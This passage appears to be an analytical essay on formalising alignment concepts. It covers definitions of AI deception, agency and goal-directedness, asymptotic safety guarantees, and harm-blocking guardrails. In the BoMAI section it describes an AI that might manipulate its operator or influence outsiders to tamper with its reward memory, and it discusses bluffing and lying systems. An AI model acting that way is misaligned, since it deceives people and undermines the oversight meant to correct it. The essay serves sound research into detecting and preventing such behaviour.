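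## How should one choose among rival definitions of deception, agency and goal-directedness?

Researchers have written several precise definitions of an agent, and the definitions disagree even about a thermostat. Definitions of deception and goal-directedness disagree in similar ways. The differences are easiest to see with three systems:

- A thermostat turns the heating on when a room is colder than the target temperature and off when it is warmer. Its display shows the target, which people often mistake for the current temperature.
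- A lookup table lists the move a skilled chess player would make in every position. It plays these moves without calculating anything. (No real table could be this large.)
- A poker program works out from the rules how to win as much as possible from its opponent. It sometimes bets on a weak hand to make the opponent fold.

### Deception

Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues published a formal definition of deception in 2023. As *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) restates it, agent S deceives agent T about a claim φ if:

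1. S intentionally causes T's decision or action;
2. T believes φ, and φ is false;
3. S does not believe that φ is true.

*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) defines belief and intention in structural causal games, which are diagrams that show how the players' choices and other variables affect each other. Both definitions refer only to behaviour. A player T believes φ if, roughly, T acts as though φ were true. A player S intends an outcome if the outcome is S's reason for choosing a policy, so that S would no longer mind using a different policy if the outcome were guaranteed anyway.

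The poker program's bluff meets all three conditions. Suppose the pot is £100, the program bets £100 on a weak hand, and the opponent folds. The program intends the fold, because it would have no reason to bluff if the opponent were certain to fold anyway. The opponent acts as though the hand were strong, but the program does not, because it would fold if the opponent raised.

However, the opponent may not have a false belief in the ordinary sense. Suppose the opponent knows that one in four of the program's bets is a bluff. Calling wins £200 a quarter of the time and loses £100 otherwise, an average loss of £25. The opponent is therefore right to fold and has made no mistake about the odds.

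*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* also gives a behavioural version for algorithms that does not require intention. An algorithm is deceptive if it causes someone to accept a false claim φ and does not itself operate as though φ were true. The thermostat qualifies when someone reads "21" on the display and accepts that the room is at 21 degrees, while the thermostat keeps heating because the room is colder. The lookup table qualifies when it copies a move that the skilled player would have made as a trap. Neither chose its behaviour to bring about an outcome, so neither meets Ward's first condition.

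Other recent definitions draw the line in different places:

- *AI Deception* (2025) ignores intention but requires the false belief to benefit the sender. Before applying this to the thermostat, someone has to decide what would benefit a thermostat.
- *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) requires a deliberate attempt to create or maintain a belief that the language model itself considers false. Attempts can fail, so a bluff would count even if the opponent called it. On Ward's definition it wouldn't.
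- *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) requires the deceiver to keep an accurate picture of the facts in private. This excludes a chatbot that invents a date with no idea whether it is right, whereas Ward's third condition only requires that the chatbot not believe the date.

### Agency

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two explanations of a system's behaviour. A device follows a rule that turns inputs into outputs, and an agent pursues a goal more or less competently. If both explanations start out equally likely, then after inputs x and outputs y:

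P(agent | x, y) = M_g(y | x) / (M_g(y | x) + M_d(y | x))

M_g(y | x) is the probability of the outputs given the inputs, averaged over the goals an agent might have. M_d(y | x) is the same probability averaged over the rules a device might follow.

In one test, a triangle in a grid world went straight to a magenta balloon. The natural logarithm of the probability was −11.31 for the agent explanation and −18.16 for the device explanation, which makes the agent explanation about 940 times as likely. When the triangle ran in circles, the device explanation was much more likely.

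Orseau and colleagues put the thermostat "on the knife edge" because its rule and its goal are about equally simple to describe. The lookup table resembles another of their examples, the network in AlphaGo that picks Go moves without looking ahead. Describing that network as a device means listing all its weights, but "it wants to win" is a short description, so the network counts as an agent, and by the same reasoning so does the table.

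Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, ask instead whether a system would change its policy if its actions had different effects. Let D be what the system does and D̃ the rule that determines it. Any other variable W has a rule W̃ of its own. D is an agent's decision if there is some W for which:

1. D̃ changes when W̃ changes, even after experimenters stop W from affecting anything else; and
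2. D̃ no longer responds to W̃ once experimenters stop D from affecting anything.

W is then something the agent values for its own sake. For example, suppose a mouse on ice chooses to go left or right, but slips the opposite way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right 90 per cent of the time, so choosing right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If experimenters start putting the cheese mostly on the left, and the mouse learns this, it switches to the left. It would have no reason to switch if its choice no longer affected where it ended up. The mouse is therefore an agent that values getting the cheese.

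Kenton and colleagues count a system as an agent if it would adapt its behavior when its actions had different effects. The thermostat isn't an agent, because if someone replaced the heater with a cooler, it would still switch the cooler on in a cold room. The lookup table isn't one either, because it would make the same moves if the rules of chess changed. The poker program is an agent, because it would recalculate. Kenton and colleagues also count the thermostat together with its designers as an agent, since the designers would have built a different thermostat for a cooler. For the same reason, they count the process of training a system by reinforcement learning as an agent, but generally not the trained policy, which can no longer adapt.

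This affects deception too, because the 2023 experiments use Kenton and colleagues' definition of an agent. If the poker program's owners froze its strategy, it would make the same bluffs but would no longer count as an agent, so it couldn't deceive anyone by itself.

Vanessa Kosoy's measure of "goal-directed intelligence" depends on how hard it is to do as well as the system does. A policy π scores at least g if there are beliefs ζ and a utility function U such that every policy π′ that does at least as well as π, judged by ζ and U, satisfies:

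C(π′) ≥ D(ζ₀‖ζ) + C(U) + g

C combines a program's length with the time and memory it needs. ζ₀ is a standard set of beliefs that gives more weight to simple environments, and D(ζ₀‖ζ) measures how far ζ departs from it. If the beliefs and the utility function contribute 300 units in total, and the lowest C among policies that do as well is 10,000, then g is 9,700. A thermostat's rule is hardly more complicated than its goal, so its g is close to zero.

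Any policy maximizes some utility function, such as one that rewards the system for doing exactly what it does. Maximizing such a function does not raise a policy's score on Kosoy's measure, because the function takes about as long to describe as the policy itself.

The lookup table's score depends on whether computing time counts as well as program length. Kosoy also has a version in which only length counts. A short program that searches every possible game of chess would play at least as well as the table, so in this version the table scores low on aiming to win. When computing time counts too, the search is heavily penalized because it takes enormously long, and the table can score highly.

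More recent accounts are often broader or less formal. In *A Matter of Time* (2026), a system's most basic goal must come from its own organization, as a living thing's need to survive does, and agency requires more than this. None of the three systems would qualify. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a test that grades purpose from level 0, for purely reactive systems, to level 4, for systems that direct themselves. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) offers a working definition that includes goals and memory but leaves a formal model to later research, so a prover can't use it yet.

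### Goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming that it has a certain goal. They call their measure maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). For one decision D with k options:

MEG_U(π) = max over m of E_π[ln m(D | s) − ln(1/k)]

Here π is the system's actual policy, U is the goal, s is what the system observes, and E_π is an average over its behaviour. Each model m achieves some level of success at U and is otherwise as random as possible. If the system makes several decisions, one adds up the terms for each.

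Suppose a mouse can see the cheese and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. The best model gives this an 80 per cent chance, so its average score is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50. Random guessing scores ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69, so the mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese gets the maximum of 0.69, and so does a mouse that always avoids it, because its behaviour is just as predictable from the goal.

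A thermostat that always switches correctly also gets 0.69 per decision. A chess move chosen from 30 possible moves can score at most ln 30 ≈ 3.4, so a 40-move game can score at most 136. A thermostat that makes one decision a minute exceeds that total in about three and a quarter hours. Comparing such different systems by their total MEG is therefore misleading.

The table shows the verdicts for each system on its own, without its designers:

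| Definition | Thermostat | Lookup table | Poker program | What decides it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception (Ward) | No | No | Yes, if the bluff works | Whether the system intends the target's action |
| Deception (behavioural) | Yes | Yes, when it sets a trap | Yes, if the bluff works | Whether the system causes a false belief |
| Agency (Orseau and colleagues) | Borderline | Yes | Yes | Whether a goal or a rule better explains the behaviour |
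| Agency (Kenton and colleagues) | No | No | Yes | Whether the system adapts when its actions have new effects |
| Kosoy's measure | Near zero | High only if computing time counts | Probably the same | How costly it is to do as well |
| MEG (MacDermott and colleagues) | Maximum | High | High, but random bluffs lower it | How well the goal predicts the choices |

### Ways to choose

A definition should at least give the right answer in cases where nobody disagrees. Kenton and colleagues object that Orseau and colleagues' approach might count a rock as an agent if it happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe, because it does its "job" perfectly. Their own definition excludes the rock because it wouldn't adapt to a wider pipe.

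But their method makes a mistake that matters more for alignment. It treats the person and the robot as a single agent in the assistance games that underlie the off-switch game, where the two share one utility function. Kenton and colleagues report this, and their correctness theorem excludes such games. A researcher who wants to know whether the robot will defer to the person needs a definition that distinguishes the two. The thermostat is a less useful test because people disagree about whether it is an agent.

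The result of applying a definition also shouldn't depend on how the system is described. Such dependence was a weakness of the power-seeking theorems, and MacDermott and colleagues show that Kenton and colleagues' definition has it too. By that definition, a model of the mouse contains an agent if it includes separate variables for the rules, but an equivalent model without those variables doesn't. MEG is the same for both models.

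MEG depends on a different choice, though, which is the set of variables that the goal might be about. Any deterministic policy has maximum MEG with respect to its own actions, so measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces would reveal very little. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) finds conceptual and technical problems with MEG's definition. It concludes that no measure of goal-directedness is objective, and that each one only shows how well some model fits a system.

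Some of these quantities are much easier to measure than others. To apply the behavioural definition of deception to the thermostat, a researcher can ask people how warm they think the room is. Testing for intention means finding out what a system would have done if the outcome had been guaranteed. MacDermott and colleagues calculated MEG for policies in a grid of 40 squares, but they warn that it may be intractable for large systems. The length-only version of Kosoy's measure depends on the length of the shortest program for a task, which no algorithm can calculate in general.

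A definition that is awkward to measure can still lead to useful results. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system influences next week's outcomes only through tomorrow's, it must be at least as goal-directed towards tomorrow's outcomes as towards next week's. Researchers may therefore not have to look far ahead to find evidence of long-term goals.

Kenton and colleagues used their definition to re-examine a published argument that a recommendation system was safe. The system chose content to maximize the clicks predicted by a model of the user, instead of real clicks. According to the argument, this removed any incentive to change the user's opinions. But if developers build the click predictor from past users' reactions, the system's policy depends on how its recommendations change opinions, which the original diagram didn't show.

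The most convincing evidence for a definition might be that people who started from different ideas arrived at equivalent ones. In the 1930s, mathematicians found that several very different definitions of "computable" picked out the same functions, which helped persuade them that they had the right concept. There is no comparable result for agency. The nearest is Kenton and colleagues' proof that, under their assumptions, one can translate a diagram of a game into a causal diagram and back without losing anything, but both diagrams belong to the same theory. The definitions of agency in the table can't be equivalent as they stand, because they classify the lookup table differently.

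### Do agents need a model of the world?

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a theorem that depends closely on what counts as an agent. Their agent is a policy that receives a goal ψ, along with everything that has happened so far, and chooses an action. For every goal with at most n successive steps, it must satisfy:

P(agent achieves ψ) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(the best possible policy achieves ψ)

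Here δ is the agent's failure rate relative to the best policy. The environment has finitely many states, which the agent can observe completely. The agent can get from any state to any other, and the probabilities never change. Let P be the probability that a given action in one state leads to another. Then anyone who can query the agent can calculate an estimate of P with an error of at most:

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

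The method is to offer the agent choices between two incompatible goals. For example, someone could ask a robot to make a sticky door open either at least 60 times in 100 tries or fewer than 60 times. A competent robot pursues the more likely result, so the person can work out roughly how often the door opens by repeating the choice with different numbers.

If P is 1/2 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.075 for goals with 101 steps and 0.024 for goals with 1,001. The estimate can be poor for rare events. If P is instead one in 10,000, the error with 101 steps can be up to about 15 times P, so the agent need not have learned how likely a rare accident is.

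The result does not hold for an agent whose goals concern only immediate outcomes. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can extract any useful bound on the probabilities from such an agent, even an optimal one, because it can choose well by identifying which action is more likely to succeed without estimating how likely each is.

The chess table has only one goal, so the theorem doesn't cover it either. A far larger table, with good moves for every goal, would meet the definition. It would contain a world model in the sense that one could calculate the probabilities from its moves, even though it never uses those probabilities to plan. Kenton and colleagues generally wouldn't count such a fixed policy as an agent, so one can't simply combine their results with this theorem.

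Papers that cite the result can easily drop these conditions. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a paper about language-model agents, cites it as establishing that general-purpose agents need world models. Language-model agents often work in environments they can't fully observe. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem toward such environments.

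### What a prover can settle

A prover can test whether one definition implies another. Since the behavioural definition of deception drops intention, one might expect it to cover every case that Ward's covers. Here is a simplified version of that question in Lean:

```lean
structure Case where
  causesAction : Prop  -- S intentionally causes T's action
  causesBelief : Prop  -- S causes T to accept φ
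  tBelieves    : Prop  -- T believes φ
  sBelieves    : Prop  -- S believes φ
  phi          : Prop  -- φ itself

def Ward (c : Case) : Prop :=
  c.causesAction ∧ c.tBelieves ∧ ¬c.phi ∧ ¬c.sBelieves

def Behavioural (c : Case) : Prop :=
  c.causesBelief ∧ ¬c.phi ∧ ¬c.sBelieves

theorem not_implied : ¬ ∀ c, Ward c → Behavioural c := by
  sorry
```

A prover could replace this `sorry` at once, because Ward's conditions require S to cause T's action but not T's belief. Suppose a mistaken radio report has convinced Tara that a bridge is closed, but Sam knows it's open. He wants her out of the house for an hour, so he asks her to fetch some milk, and she takes the long way round. Sam meets Ward's three conditions as stated above. But because the radio report caused Tara's belief, he meets neither the behavioural definition nor the standard philosophical one, which *Mechanistic Interpretability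 Needs Philosophy* (2025) gives as intentionally causing another agent to form a false belief.

In the simplified version, a prover can choose any combination of true and false, including ones that could never occur. A serious version would define causing, intending and believing within a structural causal game, and the prover would have to construct a whole game like the one between Sam and Tara. That task would be harder but still precisely defined.

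A prover could also work on Kosoy's conjectures about her measure. One is, roughly, that a sufficiently goal-directed policy has well-defined beliefs and a well-defined utility function. She later came to think her formal statement of it was false, but that a different version might work. A prover could usefully search for counterexamples to each new version.

A prover can show that two definitions differ, but not which one captures what people are worried about. It can't decide, for example, whether Sam deceived Tara. If people think he did, the case counts against the behavioural definition, and if they think he didn't, it counts against Ward's.

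### Different definitions for different uses

Researchers may not need a single definition for every purpose. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) argues that a broad behavioural definition is useful for classifying risks, because it groups behaviour that can cause similar harm, from strategic play in games to flattery. The same definition is too coarse to explain why a model behaved as it did. A manufacturer can decide whether to change a thermostat's display without asking whether the thermostat intends to mislead, but predicting whether a language model will mislead people in a new situation requires knowing why it misled them before.

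For agency too, it seems most sensible to choose a definition that suits the question being studied, because the definitions treat even simple systems very differently. Kenton and colleagues' definition suits the study of what a training process encourages, and *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts it for a wider theory of AI agents interacting with people and with each other. MEG is better suited to comparing versions of one system on the same task.

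However, the approach also makes it easier to pick whichever definition gives the answer one wants. Under Kenton and colleagues' definition, a developer could often truthfully say that a trained policy is not an agent, simply because it no longer learns. Language models complicate this because some can change their behaviour when a user tells them that circumstances have changed, even though their weights stay the same. If the owners of the poker program froze its strategy, they could validly prove that it never deceives anyone in Ward's sense, even though it would keep winning money with the same bluffs.

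## When does an asymptotic guarantee say anything about a real system?

Richens and colleagues' theorem about world models gives a maximum error for goals with any stated number of steps. Many other theorems about idealized agents describe only what happens eventually. In Lean, the two kinds of guarantee might look like this, where `risk n` is the probability that a system causes a disaster on day n:

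```lean
def InTheLimit (risk : ℕ → ℝ) : Prop :=
  ∀ ε : ℝ, 0 < ε → ∃ N : ℕ, ∀ n ≥ N, risk n < ε

def WithConstant (risk : ℕ → ℝ) (C : ℝ) : Prop :=
  ∀ n : ℕ, 1 ≤ n → risk n ≤ C / n
```

`InTheLimit` is an asymptotic guarantee. For any ε > 0, the risk stays below ε from some day N onward, but the definition sets no limit on how late N can be. A system meets the definition even if it causes a disaster every day for a million days (about 2,700 years), as long as it never causes another after that.

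`WithConstant` is a finite bound. If C is 0.5, the risk on day 100 is at most 0.5 per cent, but if C is a billion, the bound excludes nothing for the first billion days. Many published theorems are weaker because they claim only that some constant C exists, so we know that the bound halves whenever n doubles, but not how large it is today.

### Irreversible mistakes

Theorists often judge a learning agent by its regret, which is the expected total reward of the best possible policy minus the agent's own. A typical guarantee is that regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average regret per round approaches zero. Suppose the reward per round is between 0 and 1, and an agent gets no reward for 1,000 rounds and then acts perfectly. After a million rounds its average regret is at most 0.001, which is good enough for recommending films but not for learning surgery on patients.

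Some mistakes also prevent the agent from ever earning reward again. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives an example with two environments. In the first, action *a* earns a reward of 1 each time, but taking action *b* even once means earning 0 forever. In the second, the two actions are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in can't find out safely, so every algorithm does badly in at least one of them.

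Most theorists avoid this problem by assuming that there are no such traps, or by dividing time into episodes. In some episodic theorems, the world resets after each episode. In others, the theorist compares the agent in each episode with the best policy from wherever the agent has ended up. By that measure, an agent that fell into a trap in the first episode has no further regret, because even the best policy can earn nothing there. Kosoy points out that, in sufficiently general environments, algorithms designed for low regret of this kind eventually enter every trap they encounter.

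Stronger guarantees can make this worse. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) presents an agent whose behaviour eventually becomes as good as possible in any computable environment, if it plans only a limited distance ahead. But *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) proves that agents with such guarantees have to keep trying everything, so every conceivable event eventually either happens or becomes impossible for the agent to bring about. One such event is the agent's own destruction, so the agent is eventually either destroyed or incapacitated.

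Even a low average risk may be too high if a single catastrophe can't be undone. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) multiplies the chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step, so an agent with a 99.9 per cent chance per step has only a 37 per cent chance of getting through 1,000 steps. The paper therefore aims for total regret, not just average regret, that shrinks towards zero as the job gets longer. Because regret never goes away once incurred, the agent must be more careful from the first step of a longer job.

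### A finite bound that allows 350 million errors

A guarantee with an exact constant can still be weak. Ray Solomonoff's ideal predictor considers every program that might be generating its data, gives more weight to shorter programs, and updates the weights as data arrive. Suppose the data are a series of bits. Let Sₙ be the expected squared difference between the predictor's probability for the nth bit and the true probability, and let K be the length in bits of the shortest program for the true environment. *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity* states Solomonoff's result as:

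S₁ + S₂ + S₃ + … ≤ K · (ln 2)/2

The proof is short:

1. The true environment has a weight of at least 2^−K, so the predictor gives any series of bits at least 2^−K times its true probability.
2. If we score predictions by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, the predictor therefore loses at most K · ln 2 in total to someone who knows the truth.
3. The squared error on each bit is at most half the expected loss on that bit.

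For an environment that takes a billion bits (125 megabytes) to describe, the limit on total squared error is about 347 million. Each prediction's squared error is at most 1, so the bound rules out no pattern of errors in the first 347 million predictions, which would take 11 years at one per second. After a trillion predictions, it limits the average squared error to 0.00035, but the errors could all fall on the predictions that matter most. For a 1,000-bit environment, the total is at most 347. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* describes the result as the key justification for using the method on long sequences of low complexity.

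The constant also depends on how the error is defined. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) has ln 2 where the formula above has (ln 2)/2, because it adds up the errors for both possible values of each bit. The two versions agree, but combining the constant from one with the definition of error from the other would give a wrong theorem.

### When the prior spoils the guarantee

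Solomonoff's predictor only makes predictions, while AIXI, an idealized agent, uses similar predictions to choose actions. AIXI's initial weights (its prior) matter much more than the predictor's. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a "dogmatic" prior that gives every computable environment some weight but puts most of the weight on environments where any departure from a chosen policy leads to zero reward forever.

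Suppose an agent's policy earns 0.1 per step. The agent believes that departing from the policy has a 99 per cent chance of being punished with zero reward from then on, and a 1 per cent chance of earning 1 per step. It expects departing to earn only 0.01 per step on average, so it never tries it and never learns that the punishment doesn't exist. The agent can predict the results of its own policy perfectly and still act badly forever.

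*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) also showed that one of AIXI's optimality theorems has almost no content. AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. But when the set of environments contains all computable ones, every policy is Pareto optimal, even one that does nothing, because for each policy some environment rewards it and punishes the alternatives. A sanity-check lemma stating that some policy is not Pareto optimal would have exposed this, because the lemma is false.

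### Logical induction

Logical induction is the best-known asymptotic theory in alignment. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues wanted an algorithm that assigns sensible probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved or refuted them. They treat each probability as the price of a share that pays $1 if the claim is true. Every day, a slow process adds newly proved theorems to a list, the algorithm sets its prices, and traders buy and sell.

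If the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 50 cents forever, a trader could buy a share every day and make 50 cents on each. The logical induction criterion is that no trader whose strategy runs in polynomial time can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount.

Garrabrant and colleagues built an algorithm that meets this criterion and showed that the criterion implies many good properties. Suppose a program quickly writes down one theorem a day, each far harder to prove than the last. From some day on, the algorithm gives each new theorem a probability close to 1 by the day it appears, perhaps centuries before a proof is found. If the algorithm can't predict the digits of π, it eventually gives a 10 per cent chance to the claim that a particular late digit is a 7.

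"Eventually" has the same meaning here as in the Lean definition, and Garrabrant and colleagues note that they put no limit on N. The criterion still holds after any change to finitely many days of prices, so a logical inductor would remain one even if someone replaced its first million days of prices with nonsense.

One important guarantee is that the price of any provable claim approaches $1, but no algorithm can compute deadlines for every claim. Suppose an algorithm could give a deadline for any claim and any price below $1, such as "if this is provable, its price will stay above 99 cents after day 5,000". The price of an unprovable claim settles somewhere below $1, so the claim would miss one of its deadlines. An algorithm could then determine whether any claim is provable by searching for a proof and a missed deadline at the same time. This is impossible for theories as expressive as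 ordinary arithmetic. Narrower classes of claims might still have computable deadlines.

### An AI in a sealed room

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, give an asymptotic guarantee about power-seeking. Their system, BoMAI, runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who gives it rewards. BoMAI maximizes only the current episode's rewards, and opening the door ends the episode. Any power it gained over the outside world would therefore come too late to increase those rewards.

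But BoMAI has to learn how the world works, and it might learn something false. It could come to believe that its reward is whatever number the computer's memory holds, and that people outside could later alter that number. It would then have a reason to influence those people. Its past experience can't refute this belief if nobody has ever tampered with the memory.

The remedy is to penalize world-models for the memory they use during an episode. Cohen and colleagues assume that any sufficiently accurate model in which outside events affect the rewards needs more memory than the truth does, because it has to keep track of the outside world as well as the room. Their theorem is roughly:

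As the penalty becomes more severe, P(from some episode onwards, BoMAI plans only with safe models) → 1

This statement contains two limits and gives no number for how severe the penalty must be or when the safe period starts. BoMAI also learns to earn at least as much reward as a human mentor in the limit.

A later version, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), makes only informal claims about what happens before then. One is that permanent safety doesn't arise by accident, so whatever produces it is probably present from the start. This is plausible, since the room is sealed from the first episode. But the theorem would still be true if BoMAI spent its first thousand episodes trying to manipulate the operator.

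### Asking someone who knows the traps

Kosoy deals with traps by letting the agent hand over any decision to an advisor. The advisor must never enter a trap, and must choose the best long-term action with probability above ε. The agent starts with N hypotheses about the world and the advisor, picks one that fits the evidence, and follows the best plan for that hypothesis. But it takes an action only if the advisor might also take it under every hypothesis the agent still considers possible. Otherwise, it hands the decision to the advisor.

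In the example with actions *a* and *b*, the agent asks, sees the advisor choose *a*, and never has to try *b*. Kosoy proves that:

regret < C · (N⁶ · ln N · (1/ε + A) · (t + 1))^¼ · (1 − γ)^¼

Here regret is on a scale from 0 to 1, A is the number of actions, t measures the loss from recoverable mistakes, and 1/(1 − γ) is roughly how many steps ahead the agent cares about. The theorem holds only if this horizon is long enough, and it gives no value for C.

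Suppose C is 1, N is 100, ε is 0.1, A is 10 and t is 9. The bound rules nothing out until it falls below 1, which requires a horizon of more than about 9 × 10¹⁴ steps, or 29 million years at one step per second. This version of the bound has to hold for each hypothesis separately. If we only want low regret on average across the 100 hypotheses, the bound is 100 times smaller and the horizon falls to about 9 million steps, or 107 days. The choice between a worst-case and an average bound therefore matters more here than any likely improvement in C.

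The agent in the theorem needs little help, since it asks only about ten times as many questions when the horizon becomes 10,000 times longer. But real advisors make mistakes. If an advisor has a one in 10,000 chance of a fatal error on each question, the chance of at least one fatal error in 10,000 questions is 63 per cent.

Other researchers have since changed the assumptions in several ways:

- Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, replaces the advisor with an option to do nothing. The agent achieves low average regret if its inputs are independent draws from one distribution, but the bound grows exponentially with the number of features in each input. Plaut also proves that low average regret is impossible if every input is too unfamiliar.
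- *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) covers agents with imprecise beliefs, such as a model that predicts the effects of only one recommended action.
- In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026), the agent believes that negative rewards are possible, although the true environment never gives any. Its average regret relative to its best mentor approaches zero, and its own planning does not trigger any given simple event before a mentor does. The comparison with a mentor is useful for safety because it concerns who acts first, not what happens eventually. Computable approximations of this agent remain an open problem.

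### A bound that holds from the first step

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail that estimates the risk of each action and blocks those that seem too dangerous. The guardrail keeps a list of theories about the world and updates their probabilities as data arrive. If the data are independent draws from a fixed distribution, the most probable theory is eventually the true one. After enough observations, a cautious choice among plausible theories then never underestimates the risk, but the number of observations needed is unknown.

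Their other main result drops the assumption of independence and needs no waiting period. Rank the theories from most to least probable. A theory stays on the shortlist if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and everything above it. If α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, at every step and for every action:

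P(harm | true theory) ≤ the highest P(harm | theory) on the shortlist

Suppose the true theory had a prior of one in 1,000 and δ is 5 per cent, so α has to be below 0.00005. After some time, only three theories have any noticeable probability:

| Theory | Probability | Predicted risk of harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.1% |
| B | 9.99% | 1% |
| C | 0.01% | 40% |

The average predicted risk is about 0.2 per cent. But C is probable enough to stay on the shortlist, so the guardrail has to allow for a risk of 40 per cent. A simpler version of the bound, without a shortlist, can even exceed 1.

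Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail in a game with ten possible actions and 1,024 equally probable theories, in which too high a reward caused an explosion. When α was close to 0, the guardrail blocked almost every action, so the agent rarely exploded but earned little. When α was close to 1, explosions were frequent. A 95 per cent guarantee requires α to be below about 0.00005 here too. At α = 0.01, the guaranteed lower bound on the probability is −9.24, so the guarantee is vacuous.

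The bound also applies to only one action at a time. If each of 25 actions has a 10 per cent risk, the chance of an explosion is 93 per cent, even when the guardrail's estimate of every risk is exact.

The theorem assumes that the true theory is on the list, that the system can calculate the probabilities exactly, and that someone has specified harm. Bengio and colleagues leave all the practical versions of these problems open. The list is also so large that, with Solomonoff's weights, a true theory of a billion bits has a prior of 2^−1,000,000,000, so α would have to be smaller than one in 10^300,000,000. The shortlist would then keep almost every theory that the data hadn't flatly contradicted, and the guardrail would probably block nearly everything.

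In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio (2026) considers trained predictors, which only approximate these probabilities. He proves that training is unlikely to produce a predictor that leaves more than a set amount of harm after safeguards. The proof relies on assumptions about how training works and on an argument that dangerous predictors are rare because they would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. These are modelling assumptions, but researchers can at least test them on trained networks. The guarantee doesn't prevent someone from building the predictor into an agent.

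### Are limits still worth proving?

Defenders of asymptotic results can point out that an impractical algorithm still shows what is possible. Nobody can run BoMAI, but given its assumptions, it is a counterexample to the claim that every generally intelligent reward maximizer will seek power over the world. Cohen and colleagues add that formally analysing "future AI" requires first replacing it with a well-defined algorithm. Logical induction gave an exact meaning to good reasoning about unproved claims, where earlier work had mostly listed desirable properties.

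Usable bounds also often come after the first asymptotic result. Complexity theorists count an algorithm as efficient if its running time is polynomial, however large the exponent. In 2002, three computer scientists found the first polynomial-time method that always correctly decides whether a number is prime. Their first proven bound on its running time grew with roughly the 12th power of the number of digits, and later versions reduced the exponent to about 6. Practical software still mostly uses older methods that have a tiny chance of error.

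A proof that a system's risk tends to zero doesn't help a developer decide whether to release it next month, because the proof is compatible with any level of risk at that point. Developers also replace their models often, so a model may be retired before it reaches the safe period, and its replacement may have to start learning again. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) points out that regret guarantees assume a fixed rule for learning from mistakes, but an agent that can edit itself could make that rule less sensitive to correction.

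I think this objection is decisive when the first failure may leave no chance to recover. When mistakes do little harm, testers can watch the error rate fall and don't need to know N in advance.

### Can provers supply the constants?

AI provers might make it easier to find explicit values for some constants. To formalize Kosoy's theorem in Lean, someone would normally have to supply a value for C, and a prover could then try to reduce it. AI systems have already helped to reduce the constant in Lorell's theorem about natural latents. But that theorem was already a finite bound, so this is only indirect evidence that AI provers can turn asymptotic guarantees into numerical bounds.

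Some limits can't be turned into computable bounds on the waiting time, as in logical induction. Others can, but the bounds depend on facts that no prover has. In Bengio and colleagues' result for independent data, the waiting time depends on how easily the data distinguish the true theory from its rivals. Suppose a rival starts out 1,000 times as probable as the true theory, and each observation favours the true theory by an average of 0.01 on a natural logarithmic scale. The two become equally probable after about ln(1,000)/0.01 ≈ 690 observations. If the average is 0.000001, it takes about 6.9 million. A prover can do this algebra, but the average depends on the true theory, which the system has yet to learn.

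## Which alignment questions resist formal statement?

Bengio's guardrail can block harmful actions only after someone has specified harm. Many alignment questions also lack a formal specification, so a prover has nothing to prove. Agency and deception have several formal definitions to choose from, but other concepts have no accepted definition, and some questions depend on facts about the world that no definition can supply.

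### What people value

In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, proposed that a very powerful AI should aim at humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition" (CEV). Roughly, this is what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and had matured together for longer. The AI would act only where these wishes agree. The idea is attractive because it doesn't treat people's current opinions as final. Treating them as final would have been a mistake in most past centuries.

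Each phrase in the definition can be made precise in more than one way. Suppose Anna would turn against eating meat if she read about factory farms first and a farmer's memoir second, but not if she read them in reverse order. A formal definition of "if she knew more" must specify an order, average over the orders, or keep only the conclusions Anna reaches in all of them.

CEV then has to combine her wishes with everyone else's. Suppose that after reflection, three equally large groups rank three policies as A, B, C; as B, C, A; and as C, A, B. Two-thirds of people prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A, so majority voting has no winner. CEV could decline to act in this case, but someone still has to decide how much agreement it needs before acting.

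Tamsin Leake's question-answer counterfactual interval (QACI) tries to avoid defining values by pointing to a person who could work them out. *the QACI alignment plan table of contents* lists it as a way to implement CEV. In outline:

1. A person receives a file with a question, thinks about it for, say, a week, and saves a file with an answer.
2. A mathematical definition locates the question file in a model of the world and separates it from everything else.
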